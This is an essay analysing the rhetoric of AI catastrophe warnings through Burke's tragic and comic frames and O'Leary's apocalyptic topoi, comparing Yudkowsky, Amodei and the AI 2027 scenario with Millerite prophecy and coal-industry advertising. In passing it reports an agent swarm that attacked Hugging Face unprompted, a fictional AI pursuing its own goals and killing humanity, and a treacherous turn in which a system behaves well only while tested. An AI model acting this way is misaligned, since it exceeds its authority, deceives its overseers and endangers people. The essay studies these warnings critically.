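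The "It" in the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* omits a qualification that Yudkowsky and Soares make early in the book, where they limit their claim to a superintelligence built with methods and knowledge like today's. The title therefore leaves out the possibility that better knowledge could help. Yudkowsky had been clearer in TIME, where he wrote that people could in principle survive making something much smarter than themselves, but that this would take precision, preparation and new scientific insights.

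A warning can present a consequence as certain without being fatalistic. A sign on the fence of an electrical substation might tell trespassers that if they touch the wires, they will die. The company that put it up wants death to sound certain so that people will stay away, and changing "will" to "could" might lead more people to climb the fence. The same words would be tragic to someone already falling toward the wires, who could no longer avoid them. Whether the book's title is tragic likewise depends on whether its readers think anyone can prevent the AI from being built.

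The remedies Yudkowsky and Soares propose in their book imply that people can still prevent the catastrophe they warn of. They want an international treaty that would put powerful computer chips where inspectors can monitor them, forbid research that makes superintelligence easier to build, and allow governments to destroy a data center that breaks the rules. They are encouraged that governments have so far avoided the nuclear war many people expected after 1945.

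Yudkowsky and Soares are themselves much more pessimistic. Two days after the TIME article appeared, Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that he did not think governments would adopt his policy, and added, "I expect that we all die." He was giving only his own view, two years before the book, but Soares told the Atlantic in 2025 that he was not saving for retirement because he didn't expect the world to be around.

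This does not make the remedies insincere, since a doctor can recommend an operation that she expects the patient to refuse. In the same note, Yudkowsky said that if a lot of people woke up one day and decided they didn't want to die, a coalition of nuclear powers could enforce the halt, and "maybe we wouldn't die". But a reader who knows what the authors expect hears both that people could save themselves and that they probably won't. The checklist has no good place for the second claim, which is a forecast about the audience rather than the machine. The book is a comic apocalypse if judged by its remedies, but close to a tragic one if judged by its authors' private forecasts.

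The other texts are easier to classify by their verbs. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement contains no forecast. Its only main verb is "should be", and it describes extinction as a risk. In TIME, Yudkowsky first calls the death of everyone on Earth "the most likely result" of building superhuman AI under anything like present conditions, but in the last lines he drops "likely" and writes "if we go ahead on this everyone will die". Amodei mostly writes "could". Judged by verbs alone, Amodei's essay and the Center's statement are comic and Yudkowsky's article is tragic, although its final prediction is still conditional.

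### Short clocks and last mistakes

Amodei nevertheless gives the shortest timeline of the four. He writes that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He is also concerned that a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

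Foust and Murphy would probably advise against such a deadline. But he proposes to lengthen the time, arguing that "an extra year or two" before AI systems reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well. Foust and Murphy assume that people have less power over events when events move quickly. That is sensible for the climate, because nobody can pause the melting of the ice, but the speed of AI development depends on what companies decide to do. A text about AI can therefore give a very short timeline and still be comic, provided that people can slow the development down.

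Yudkowsky sets no date for the catastrophe in TIME, unlike the later scenario AI 2027, which dates its events. He says that nobody can calculate in advance when the important thresholds will come, and that a laboratory might cross one without noticing. An unknown date left the future open for Augustine, but it has nearly the opposite effect for Yudkowsky, because the end depends on a human action and any large training run might be the fatal one. The field took more than 60 years to reach its present abilities, and he thinks that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long, so he considered a six-month pause inadequate.

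Yudkowsky also expects every human being and all other biological life to die. In most engineering, he argues, people fail, work out why and try again, but here "you do not get to learn from your mistakes, because you are dead". This is hard to fit into the comic frame, because Burke's comic characters make mistakes and come to see them. Some of the comic articles in Foust and Murphy's study let people rethink their choices after a flood. If Yudkowsky is right about the danger, people have to recognize the mistake before they make it.

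Even so, his characters are comic. In TIME he describes researchers who believe they are heading for catastrophe but keep working because they think others would carry on if they quit. He calls this "a stupid state of affairs", and in Burke's account, comedy replaces crime with stupidity. He is harsher about Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, who had boasted of making Google "dance", but his complaint is still that Nadella isn't taking the problem seriously. He asks the rest of humanity to help the industry out of its difficulty, not to punish it.

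Amodei's story is closer to Burke's model because it includes a mistake that people survived. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face incident and the economic damage was small, but he wants every company at the frontier to act as if it had happened to them. He includes himself among the mistaken, as Burke thought a comic teller should. Similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), an Argentine news analysis of the essay, reports that he blamed them partly on imperfect filtering of faulty training environments. A dull technical cause like this fits a comic account of an industrial accident.

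The Center for AI Safety's statement can't really be judged on its treatment of time, because it gives no timeframe. It warns of extinction, but only as a possibility. It happens to follow one of Foust and Murphy's recommendations by connecting AI to pandemics and nuclear war, which governments already treat as their responsibility.

### Who can still act?

In TIME, events are driven by a race that no participant believes they can leave. Yudkowsky thinks people outside the race can stop it. Governments would shut down the large clusters of chips, track every such chip sold, and limit the computing power anyone may use for training, lowering the limit over the years. They would have to be willing to bomb a data center that defied the ban, even at some risk that a nuclear power would retaliate. The article can persuade ordinary readers, but it gives them almost nothing to do, so the future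 may still feel closed to them even if their governments could change it.

The three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* also differ in who has to take them. In one, Amodei commits Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access much like an employee's so they can check whether the company follows its own safety practices. For another, companies in democratic countries would have to agree on limits to the pace of progress. For the third, democratic governments would have to seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

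Infobae points out that the only step Anthropic takes alone does not slow AI development. Slowing it would require, among other things, that the American government exempt the companies from antitrust law so that they could discuss it. Amodei describes some of the coordination as legally challenging. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he says that because legislation is slow, companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime.

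In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race is dangerous and that "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable", but he objects to the people who would be in charge. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he doubts that such an industry should regulate itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier* counts as comic on the checklist's question about what drives events, because it attributes them to human decisions, but the checklist has no question about who makes those decisions. On climate change, Foust and Murphy similarly worried that experts would acquire the power to define the problem and everyone else would wait for them to solve it. Amodei, though, also says that society must have a say and that a slower pace would give the public time to deliberate.

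His other essays limit what people may decide. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published that January, Amodei (2026) called the belief that doom is inevitable "false and self-fulfilling", but described humanity as entering a rite of passage that was itself "inevitable". He stated both views more plainly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which followed in November. He rejected the image of "grim cosmic dice", with a fixed chance of disaster, and said that the right choices could make the risks very small. He also said that stopping or pausing AI development was infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first, though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

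In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the hopeful part of the essay asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The complaint is reasonable, because the claim that careful work will correct a danger needs evidence just as much as the claim that everyone will die. This is true even if it may be kinder to describe the danger as correctable than as fated.

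### Where the two frames help

The frames help separate these texts by distinguishing a likely ending from a certain one, and a partial disaster from a total one. They also capture a difference that the labels "optimist" and "pessimist" miss. *We Must Pace the Frontier* treats a recent accident as a lesson, while Yudkowsky's argument implies that nobody will learn anything from the accident that matters most.

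The categories "tragic" and "comic" fit the Center for AI Safety's statement poorly. The statement has no plot, characters or timeline, so it counts as comic mainly because it contains nothing tragic, and a clause in an insurance policy would count as comic for the same reason.

Tragedy also need not encourage resignation. *Climate Tragedy* (2021) proposes that tragedy is the best genre for representing climate catastrophe, because it examines the conditions that cause mass, undeserved suffering and can incite people to rebel against them. This is a hypothesis about plays and novels, but it fits the TIME article better than Foust and Murphy's account does, since Yudkowsky is plainly not asking his readers to accept their fate. In *The Epic of Survival*, Guenther (2023) argues that both tragedy and comedy hide the political conflict causing global heating, so she prefers epic to either. Her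 criticism applies to some extent to all four AI texts, which mostly discuss what "we" or the whole world must do. Only *We Must Pace the Frontier* says much about commercial incentives, and even it hardly mentions the people who would lose money from a slower pace.

The largest difficulty is that a warning about AI usually contains two predictions, and its author may treat one as open to change and the other as settled. The chance that superintelligence kills everyone is the chance that somebody builds it, multiplied by the chance that everyone dies if they do. If each were 90%, to use invented figures, the overall chance would be 81%. Cutting either one to 10%, the first through a treaty or the second through safety research, would lower the overall chance to 9%.

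Yudkowsky and Soares think people can prevent such a system from being built, but that the resulting deaths would be practically certain if it were built with today's methods. Amodei thinks a general halt is infeasible, but that the outcome depends on how carefully companies work. Each side can therefore accuse the other of fatalism with some justification. A critic who labels either position wholly tragic or comic will miss their disagreement over whether governments could enforce a ban and whether engineers could make such a system safe in time.

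## How do AI warnings treat evil, time and authority?

The tragic and comic frames help a critic judge how much choice a story leaves people, but they don't explain why anyone believes the story. In *Arguing the Apocalypse* (1994), O'Leary wrote that he thought people accept predictions of the end at least partly because they find the speakers' arguments persuasive. He noticed that these arguments repeatedly concern evil, time and authority, and he called the three themes topoi, a term from ancient rhetoric for the standard places where a speaker looks for something to say.

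### How the three themes work together

A theodicy is an explanation of why a good and all-powerful God lets people suffer. In apocalyptic theodicy, God permits evil for now but will end it. In *Ends and Means*, a review of O'Leary's book and two others, Berger describes this as justifying evil by promising "an end to time, and therefore to evil".

The promise that evil will end gives little comfort to people who are suffering unless they have some idea how long they must wait. The speaker therefore has to say where in history they stand. Ordinary observation can't settle this, so the speaker also needs an authority, such as a vision or a sacred text, to make the date more than a guess.

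William Miller's movement shows all three at work. The Long View's *Arguing the Apocalypse*, another review of the book, reports that many American Protestants in the early nineteenth century hoped to rid the world of evil gradually and campaigned against slavery and alcohol. Some of these campaigns had made almost no progress after years of mass meetings, and some campaigners began to doubt that anyone could reform the present world. Miller's preaching gave them a reason for the failure. According to Berger, O'Leary found that Miller was most popular among former reformers, who had come to think America's evils lay partly in "the nature of the cosmos".

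Miller based his authority on the Bible and arithmetic. The Book of Daniel says that 2,300 days will pass before the cleansing of the sanctuary. Miller took each day to mean a year, and the cleansing to mean Christ's return. He counted from 457 BC, when by his reckoning a Persian king ordered the rebuilding of Jerusalem, and subtracting 457 from 2,300 gave him 1843. Readers could repeat the sum themselves instead of trusting a private vision, and he and his colleagues invited criticism and answered it in print. The Millerites also treated their own preaching as evidence, because they expected a great effort to convert people in the last days and were now making one.

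Berger thinks O'Leary's theory explains how Miller argued but not why anyone would long for the world to end. He quotes a passage in which Miller describes the Savior's arrival with mounting excitement. The complaint is fair for the Millerites but matters less for AI catastrophe warnings, because most of the people who issue them dread the end they describe.

Later scholars have applied the topoi to politics. A 2023 study in the Journal of Argumentation in Context used them to analyze arguments by Donald Trump and by fighters for the jihadist group ISIS. The theory suits both cases well because people believed they were fighting for God against enemies who represented evil. Most warnings about AI include neither a God nor an evil enemy.

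O'Leary had already examined a case without a wicked enemy, the New Madrid earthquake prediction, in a 1997 article. There he also disputed the sociologist Daniel Bell's distinction between prophecy and prediction, arguing that they share a form and that both get their effect from anxiety, hope, fear and excitement about the future.

### Evil: the machine, the companies and the race

In most versions of the AI catastrophe argument, the machine doesn't hate anybody. It is often compared to a builder who has nothing against ants but pours concrete over an anthill because he wants a house there. Douglas's *Revenge Is a Genre Best Served Old*, a study of apocalypse in the literature and politics of the Christian right, lists vindication, resentment, righteous hatred of enemies and the wish to see them destroyed among the main feelings that apocalypse involves. These feelings have no obvious object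 when the danger is an indifferent machine, and although a person might hate it anyway, the argument gives no reason to.

O'Leary thought his model fitted an earthquake, which has no motive either, so the lack of malice is not the main difficulty. A larger one is that Miller saw the end as the cure for evil, which is why a believer could look forward to 1843. In an AI catastrophe warning, the end is itself the evil, and readers are supposed to hope that it never comes. If a superintelligence kills everyone, this doesn't justify anybody's earlier suffering, so the warnings don't fit O'Leary's model as an account of why evil exists.

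The hopes of some AI enthusiasts fit the apocalyptic pattern better. They see death as the great evil and hope a friendly superintelligence will abolish it, so for them a coming event would redeem the present. In *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, a hostile New Statesman essay, Watkins (2025) argues that this hope motivates Yudkowsky's work. He quotes the eulogy Yudkowsky wrote for his brother, who died in 2004 at the age of 19, and concludes that Yudkowsky was always writing "about and against death". That may describe Yudkowsky's early enthusiasm for superhuman AI, but it is a strained reading of his book with Soares, in which they ask governments to forbid the machine that might have abolished death.

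AI companies are better candidates for the role of the wicked. Some of their leaders signed the 2023 statement that AI poses a risk of extinction, and they kept building it. A speaker can accuse them of knowingly endangering everybody for money, which closely fits O'Leary's topos of evil because it gives listeners culprits to be angry with. But a more charitable explanation is that each leader thinks somebody less careful would build the technology anyway. Blaming the whole danger on one executive would also be scapegoating, since a successor would face the same competitors.

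A race that nobody chose is harder to fit into an account of evil. Suppose four companies are racing, and the chance of disaster is 20%. If one company quits, the chance falls to 19% and that company loses its business. If all four quit, the chance falls to almost nothing. In this invented case, each company could truthfully say that quitting alone would barely help, even if they would all prefer that everybody stopped. The harm comes from the way the race is set up, so removing a bad person from it would change little.

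The former reformers who joined Miller held a similar view of evil, no longer blaming it only on ignorance or apathy. But they concluded that only God could remove it, whereas companies and governments made the AI race and might end it by agreement. Rayner observes that prophecies of doom carry strong moral demands, either to reform conduct in time or to build a better order after the collapse. Warnings about the race keep the demand for reform but have no villain, so they fit O'Leary's account only partly. These warnings are probably more accurate than a story about wicked companies, but an angry reader can do less in response to them.

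### Time: a scenario with dates

Miller named a year. Most people who warn about AI avoid doing so, but the nonprofit AI Futures Project has published a story with dates throughout, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. The story follows an American company that uses its AI systems to speed up its own research. AI takes over the company's programming around the start of 2027, and superintelligence follows within the year. That autumn, the company finds signs that its newest system is pursuing its own goals, and a small committee has to decide whether to keep using it.

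The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps going because China is close behind, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the company restricts the system, brings in outside experts and builds AI that people can better understand. Humanity survives, though a few people end up with enormous power.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote the race ending first and say they weren't aiming for any particular outcome. They then added a more hopeful branch that starts from roughly the same premises. In O'Leary's terms, the two endings are a tragedy and a comedy that share most of their plot. Late in the race ending, nobody can stop the machines. But whether the story gets that far depends on a decision people make earlier, whereas Miller's date did not depend on any human decision.

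Kokotajlo and his colleagues also say that the scenario isn't a recommendation and that their goal is "predictive accuracy". In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland explains that when they began writing, the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast. The median is the date by which a forecaster thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened. By the time they published, 2027 was only their most likely single year, and their medians were somewhat later. They added a note about this in November 2025, more than seven months after publication, "to prevent misunderstandings".

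The most likely year for an event can be earlier than the median year. In an invented example, a forecaster gives a 10% chance that an event happens before 2027, 20% that it happens in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 45% over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the event has only a 30% chance of happening by the end of that year, and the median is 2029. A reader who sees *AI 2027* on the cover will probably take the date to mean more than the single most likely year.

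The detail has a similar effect. Lifland says the story was meant to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, and he accepts that vaguer claims are more likely to be true. If a story contains ten independent details and each has a 90% chance of being right, there is about a 35% chance that all ten are right. Yet readers often find a story more believable when it has more detail. This is a good reason not to treat the scenario as a single prediction that either comes true or fails.

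### Grading the scenario

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) compared their scenario with what had happened in 2025. They gave each quantitative prediction a pace, where 1 meant that progress matched the scenario and 0.5 meant that it was half as fast. They put the overall pace at roughly 65% of the scenario's and said that most of the qualitative predictions were on track.

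The scenario appeared in April 2025, about 21 months before the start of 2027 and 33 months before its end. They calculated that at 65% of the scenario's speed, those periods would become about 32 and 51 months, so the rise from automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to the middle of 2029. They expected it to take somewhat longer because growth in computing power and staff would slow. In July, with more data, they raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%, which moves the range to August 2027 through the end of 2028.

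People who grade their own work can be lenient, but here they chose the less flattering method. Averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they thought averaging over categories was a better measure and used the lower figure it produced. The qualitative results are harder to check, because somebody has to judge whether a loosely worded description came true.

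The revised forecasts have moved in both directions. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) mostly concern an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes the most recent change of mind.

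| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 is the most likely year for human-level AI, with the authors' medians somewhat later |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder is late 2029 |
| April 2026 | His median for an automated coder moves up to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | The authors' timelines become slightly shorter |
| November 2026 | Kokotajlo writes that the "intelligence explosion" seems to be coming "in 2027 after all" |

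The rows don't all concern the same event. An intelligence explosion is the rapid rise in ability that recursive self-improvement might cause, and an automated coder is an earlier step toward it. A reader who treats the dates as changing predictions of one event will see more inconsistency than there is, though a sympathetic reader could use the differences between events to excuse almost any inconsistency.

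The forecasters had at first relied on measurements by METR, a research nonprofit, of how long a programming task an AI can complete. In August they wrote that this approach had "huge weaknesses". It was unclear what length of task would correspond to an automated coder, and people disagreed strongly about how fast the trend would accelerate. They added measures of how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies and how much revenue AI earns. The new methods barely changed the forecast dates. This could mean that several kinds of evidence agree, or that the forecasters chose methods whose results looked reasonable to them.

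An outside check of *AI 2027* gives a less favorable result. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared the scenario with data from OpenAI and Google about work inside those companies. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. Naam argues that this is because real work is messier than test tasks, which have to be tidy enough for a computer to mark.

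By contrast, the November revision relied on METR's conclusion that month that AI development at Anthropic was running at very roughly twice its earlier pace, mostly because AI was helping with the work. The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, because METR used scores on well-specified tests and Naam used ordinary research tasks at a different company. Naam says little about Anthropic because it hasn't released comparable data. Still, his result is a reason to doubt that faster gains in test scores will soon bring equally fast progress on real research.

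### What prophets did with missed dates

Miller first expected Christ to return by the spring of 1844. When that date passed, others in the movement settled on October 22. After the second failure, which became known as the Great Disappointment, the core of the movement kept the date but decided that it marked an event in heaven, which nobody on Earth could check. They believed this event had prepared the way for Christ's return at some unspecified time. Adventist Heritage (1995), a journal published for the Seventh-day Adventists, who grew out of this group, notes that many followers kept trusting the "essential rightness" of Miller's calculations.

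Hal Lindsey, whose book *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970) made him the best-known American writer on biblical prophecy, was more careful. Jesus had said that "this generation" would see all the signs fulfilled, and Lindsey took this to mean people alive when Israel became a state in 1948. He suggested that a biblical generation lasts about 40 years, which pointed to 1988 for the Rapture, when Christ would take believers up to heaven. According to The Long View, O'Leary thought Lindsey's reasoning was much weaker than Miller's, even granting the premises, and Lindsey never answered his critics in print.

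Lindsey's prediction for 1988 did not come true, but he had phrased it tentatively. In *The Cultural Adaptation of Apocalyptic Imagery*, Stand compares the 1970 book with Lindsey's *Apocalypse Code*, published in 1997. By then a publisher was calling him the father of modern-day Bible prophecy.

Other writers allowed a generation to be longer. Kristin Hill's *Rapture Rhetoric* (2007), a thesis on the best-selling *Left Behind* novels, quotes the novelists, Tim LaHaye and Jerry Jenkins, as saying that a generation can mean 20, 40, 80 or 100 years. They also said it might last as long as one person who had understood the events of 1948 was still alive. A child of ten in 1948 would turn 110 in 2048, so the prediction can't be proved wrong until about the middle of the century. Hill borrows the term "narrative plasticity" for keeping the main story fixed while changing the details to fit events.

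The Long View points out that Miller's movement collapsed in little more than a decade, while the revival Lindsey led was still going after thirty years. Miller's clearer argument collapsed sooner because people could see that it had failed. Prophets therefore have an incentive to be vague, and forecasters who publish dates and score them give up some of the protection that vagueness provides.

*AI 2027* is much less open to reinterpretation than Lindsey's prophecy. Its authors stated numbers in advance, reported how far events fell short of them, and moved their dates later as well as earlier. They also offered prizes for the best rival scenarios. O'Leary's account of time fits the dated story closely but the revisions only partly.

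However, a forecast spread over many years can't fail on any one day. Kokotajlo's April median of mid-2028 meant he saw about an even chance that an automated coder would arrive later, so its absence in 2029 wouldn't refute him. It should still count against him, and the more probability he had assigned to the years that passed, the more it should count. A single scenario is too little to judge any forecaster by, so readers need a long record of forecasts.

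Some people who expect an early date don't stake everything on it. Hill writes that Miller's followers sold their possessions and left their homes. By contrast, Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, calls it a clear mistake to give superintelligence in 2027 no significant chance, but is equally critical of a plan that works only if it arrives then. He thinks AI that can automate all AI research is somewhat less likely than not to appear in 2027, which makes him more cautious than the AI Futures Project.

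### Authority: what can an outsider check?

In a religious apocalypse, the speaker usually borrows authority from a text. Lindsey had a master's degree in theology from Dallas Theological Seminary (Balmer, 2024, *Evangelical Christians once agitated for women, prisoners, the poor and ending slavery*), but he said an interpreter should "stand aside and let the prophets speak". Hill, following Brummett, calls this technique "apocalyptic transfer". The speaker appears humble before the text, while readers come to think he understands it better than they could.

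People who warn about AI have no scripture to cite, so they need other kinds of support. Kokotajlo and his colleagues mention several near the start of *AI 2027*, including trend extrapolations, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI and earlier forecasting successes. An outsider can redo an extrapolation or look up an old forecast, but can't check what somebody learned at OpenAI.

Readers have to take the least on trust when an argument is technical, because anyone can inspect its premises. Miller set out his premises too, and his readers could confirm that 2,300 minus 457 is 1,843, but he was wrong about what the 2,300 days meant. Similarly, someone can follow every step of an argument about superintelligence and still not know whether its premises hold for a machine that doesn't exist yet. Researchers can test some of the premises on present systems, though, so O'Leary's topos of authority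 fits these arguments only weakly.

The premise of a treacherous turn makes the argument harder to test, because a system waiting for its chance would also behave well in a test. O'Leary noticed something similar in apocalyptic speakers, who deny the credentials of people who disagree with them and treat the disagreement as another sign of the end. The resemblance is limited because the AI claim is about deception by a machine, not about human critics. Researchers can also look for deception in other ways, such as examining a system's internal workings. A speaker who accepted no result as reassuring would be much closer to the pattern O'Leary described.

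Opponents sometimes answer a technical argument by attacking the person who makes it. Watkins devotes much of his essay to Yudkowsky's unfinished schooling, fan fiction and unpleasant admirers, and gives hardly any reasons to reject Yudkowsky's conclusion. He also says Yudkowsky denies that AI could ever share human values, which is a stronger claim than Yudkowsky made in his TIME article. At the end, Watkins admits that he can't tell whether AI will one day kill everyone.

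Credentials are easier to verify than arguments. Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and he has warned that systems more intelligent than people may take control from them. Readers don't need to understand the mathematics to see that he knows a great deal about neural networks.

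It is less clear how well Hinton's knowledge of AI helps him predict what societies will do with it. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still need radiologists. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award in computing with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, thinks fears of extinction are badly exaggerated. When equally distinguished experts disagree, an outsider has to examine their arguments. Hinton's credentials are a good reason to listen to him, but they only partly fit O'Leary's theory, because his audience can compare him with other experts and with his own record.

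Insiders claim to know something the public doesn't. In July 2026, AI company employees issued a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Such a letter can show that people close to the work are worried, and it is fairly persuasive when the signers would lose money from a slowdown. But employees may also overestimate the power of a technology they have devoted their careers to. Outsiders learn what the employees believe without seeing most of what led them to believe it.

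METR tried to do better with its November report. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish called the material proprietary and said it could have helped competitors speed up their own research. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. Critics also questioned METR's independence because it relies on Anthropic's cooperation.

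In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that someone who looks only at publicly available models could reasonably argue that, apart from one jump, progress hasn't sped up. The acceleration appears when unreleased models are included. He also mentions that METR's own team had not expected to find much acceleration. This counts slightly in the report's favor, because people are less likely to have imagined a result they didn't expect.

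O'Leary's topos of authority fits most closely here, because a small group says it has seen where events are heading and everybody else has to decide whether to believe it. Unlike a prophet's vision, which nobody else can check, the evidence is in documents that other people could read. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who fears that AI could soon overpower humanity, agrees that the debate urgently needs much more concrete evidence. Laws requiring independent audits would reduce the need for trust.

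Finally, people state their "p(doom)", a personal estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. In December 2024 Hinton put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within three decades at 10 to 20%. This figure is partly an average of other people's judgments, although it sounds like a measurement. Hinton had explained earlier that year that his own view was above 50% and that he gave a lower number to account for people who disagreed with him. Anyone who adds his figure to those people's estimates as separate evidence is therefore counting some opinions twice.

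The people who issue the most urgent AI warnings also have close ties to one another. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, said in November 2026, speaking for himself, that there was a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones calls this an outlier even among people who fear AI, and mentions Christiano's marriage to Cotra as a sign of how small their world is. LaHaye similarly drew many of his experts from a research center he had founded. People in a shared circle can still be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had each reached the same view separately.

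Even a forecast with a short deadline can be hard to test. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster within six months a 10% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and an outsider considers them equally credible. The first forecaster therefore gives a 90% chance of no disaster, and the second gives 99.9%. If the six months pass without one, the outsider should shift only from 50–50 to about 47–53. A disaster would count heavily in favor of the first forecaster, but if it killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from it. An estimate is more useful when its author breaks it into parts, such as the chance that companies build a superintelligence by a certain year and the chance that they lose control of it, because outsiders can dispute each part and check some of them before any disaster. If the author gives only a percentage, outsiders mostly have to trust the author, and to that extent the estimate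 fits O'Leary's theory.

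## Do opponents of AI warnings use apocalyptic rhetoric too?

People who reject warnings of AI catastrophe sometimes predict their own catastrophe, in which regulation, or the fear behind it, ruins the country. Rhetoric scholars have studied similar stories in the American coal industry's publicity.

### Coal and the "no-job zone"

Peeples, Bsumek and colleagues (2014), in *Industrial Apocalyptic*, use the title phrase for stories people tell about the coming ruin of an industry or a wider economic system to influence public opinion and policy. They studied Greenpeace's archive of coal advertisements from 1921 to 2012, two campaigns the coal industry supported, and articles and books by the industry's political allies. They compared these with the environmental warnings in Foust and Murphy's study of climate news.

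One advertisement imitated West Virginia's roadside welcome sign, with yellow text claiming that the Environmental Protection Agency had turned the state into "a federal no-job zone". Smaller text warned of "economic dead zones" across six states. A 2007 advertisement in Kansas showed Vladimir Putin, Hugo Chávez and Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, and asked why they were smiling. Kansas had refused air-quality permits to a coal plant, and the sponsors claimed that the state would now import gas from these men's countries and that hostile governments would control its energy. The sponsors wanted readers to call their state representatives. The official who refused the permits had cited the risks of carbon dioxide, but the sponsors did not try to explain his reasoning or the governor's.

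Peeples and colleagues found the same pattern throughout the coal campaigns. Each warned that disaster was near and blamed inept, malicious culprits who could not be reformed, so the public had to oppose or remove them. The campaigns treated their audience as blameless. Environmentalists, by contrast, tend to tell people that their own cars and lawns contribute to the problem and ask them to change how they live. The coal campaigns asked for a vote or a phone call, which Peeples and colleagues think is one reason the campaigns' predictions met less resistance.

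The stories rely on burlesque, Burke's term for ridicule that leaves out whatever would excuse its target. In the 2012 video "If I Wanted America to Fail", an actor lists what he would do to ruin the country, such as making cheap energy expensive and sending federal agents to raid guitar factories. He ends by saying he supposes he "wouldn't change a thing", implying that the government already does all this. Leaving out the regulators' reasons makes them look like tyrants, and makes an industry that spent heavily on lobbying and wants things to stay as they are look like a rebel.

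The ads also left out other causes of the industry's trouble, including cheap natural gas and machines that replaced miners. Two days after the 2012 election, Murray Energy laid off 102 miners in Ohio and blamed President Obama's "war on coal", but it was hiring again by January.

Peeples and colleagues complain that journalists and scholars, including Foust and Murphy, apply the word "apocalyptic" almost entirely to environmentalists. When only one side is called apocalyptic, the other seems moderate and reasonable even if it also predicts ruin. Industry escapes the label partly because it calls for a return to traditional free-market principles, which doesn't sound radical.

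The complaint is fair, but the study can't show how common such stories were, because Peeples and colleagues didn't count them and Greenpeace, which opposes coal, had assembled the archive. They also didn't measure how audiences reacted, so their claim about weaker resistance is an impression. An industry that predicts its own ruin may also be right, since a law can close a mine.

### Optimism, costs and ruin

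No published study seems to apply this concept to AI, so this application is new and open to dispute. It requires distinguishing three kinds of claim that the word "apocalyptic" easily blurs. Suppose a government is considering a safety rule that would delay a medical AI by a year. An opponent who says the AI will cure diseases is being optimistic. One who says the delay will lead to a hundred deaths is making an ordinary argument about harm, which others can check and weigh against the rule's benefits. One who says the rule will destroy American medicine and leave the country at the mercy of its enemies is using industrial apocalyptic.

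The investor Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm funds AI companies, published two long attacks on AI fears in 2023. The essay *Why AI Will Save the World* came out in June, and *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, a declaration of principles, followed in October. Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the surveillance company Palantir, gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in 2025. A journalist who obtained the recordings describes them in Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025). The other two texts in the table come from the Trump administration. David Sacks, a technology investor, was the White House's adviser on AI when he posted his remarks on X, and President Trump's statement opens the AI Action Plan his administration published in July 2025.

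| Text | Predicted ruin | Who or what causes it | What the audience should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen, June 2023 | China dominates AI and displaces the Western way of life | China's Communist Party, helped by panic in the West | Build AI as fast as possible |
| Andreessen, October 2023 | Stagnation, then infighting, collapse and death | Bad ideas, among them "existential risk" and "tech ethics" | Become optimists and build |
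| Thiel, 2025 | A totalitarian world state | An Antichrist who gains power by warning of catastrophe | Think for themselves; he gives no formula |
| Sacks, October 2025 | Harm to AI startups, but no general collapse | Anthropic, by encouraging state regulation | Distrust the company's warnings |
| Trump, July 2025 | None described | Global competitors are the rivals | Win the race |

The June essay most closely resembles the coal campaigns. Andreessen calls Chinese dominance the "single greatest risk of AI", and his answer is "We win, they lose." As in the Kansas advertisement, a foreign enemy benefits when people at home are too cautious. He also describes a second catastrophe, in which a ban on AI would require a world government to watch every computer, and "we would not have a society left to protect".

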